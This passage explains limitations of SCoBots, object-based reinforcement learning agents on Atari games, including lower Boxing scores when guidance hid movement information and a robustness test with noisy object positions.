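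A designer who mistakes part of the core for noise can train an agent to reliably ignore information it needs. In Boxing, the guided agents could not see the players' previous positions or speeds, and they scored 69, compared with 97 for the unguided agents. The missing information about movement probably explains much of the loss, though the researchers didn't test this separately.

The SCoBots also had an advantage over a robot with a camera, because the researchers took the objects' positions almost without error from the game's memory. To test how much this mattered, they used a version with a neural network instead of the decision tree, hid each object 5% of the time and shifted its position by a few pixels. Only the scores in Kangaroo fell noticeably. Some games also need information that a list of objects does not contain, such as the layout of the maze in Ms. Pac-Man.
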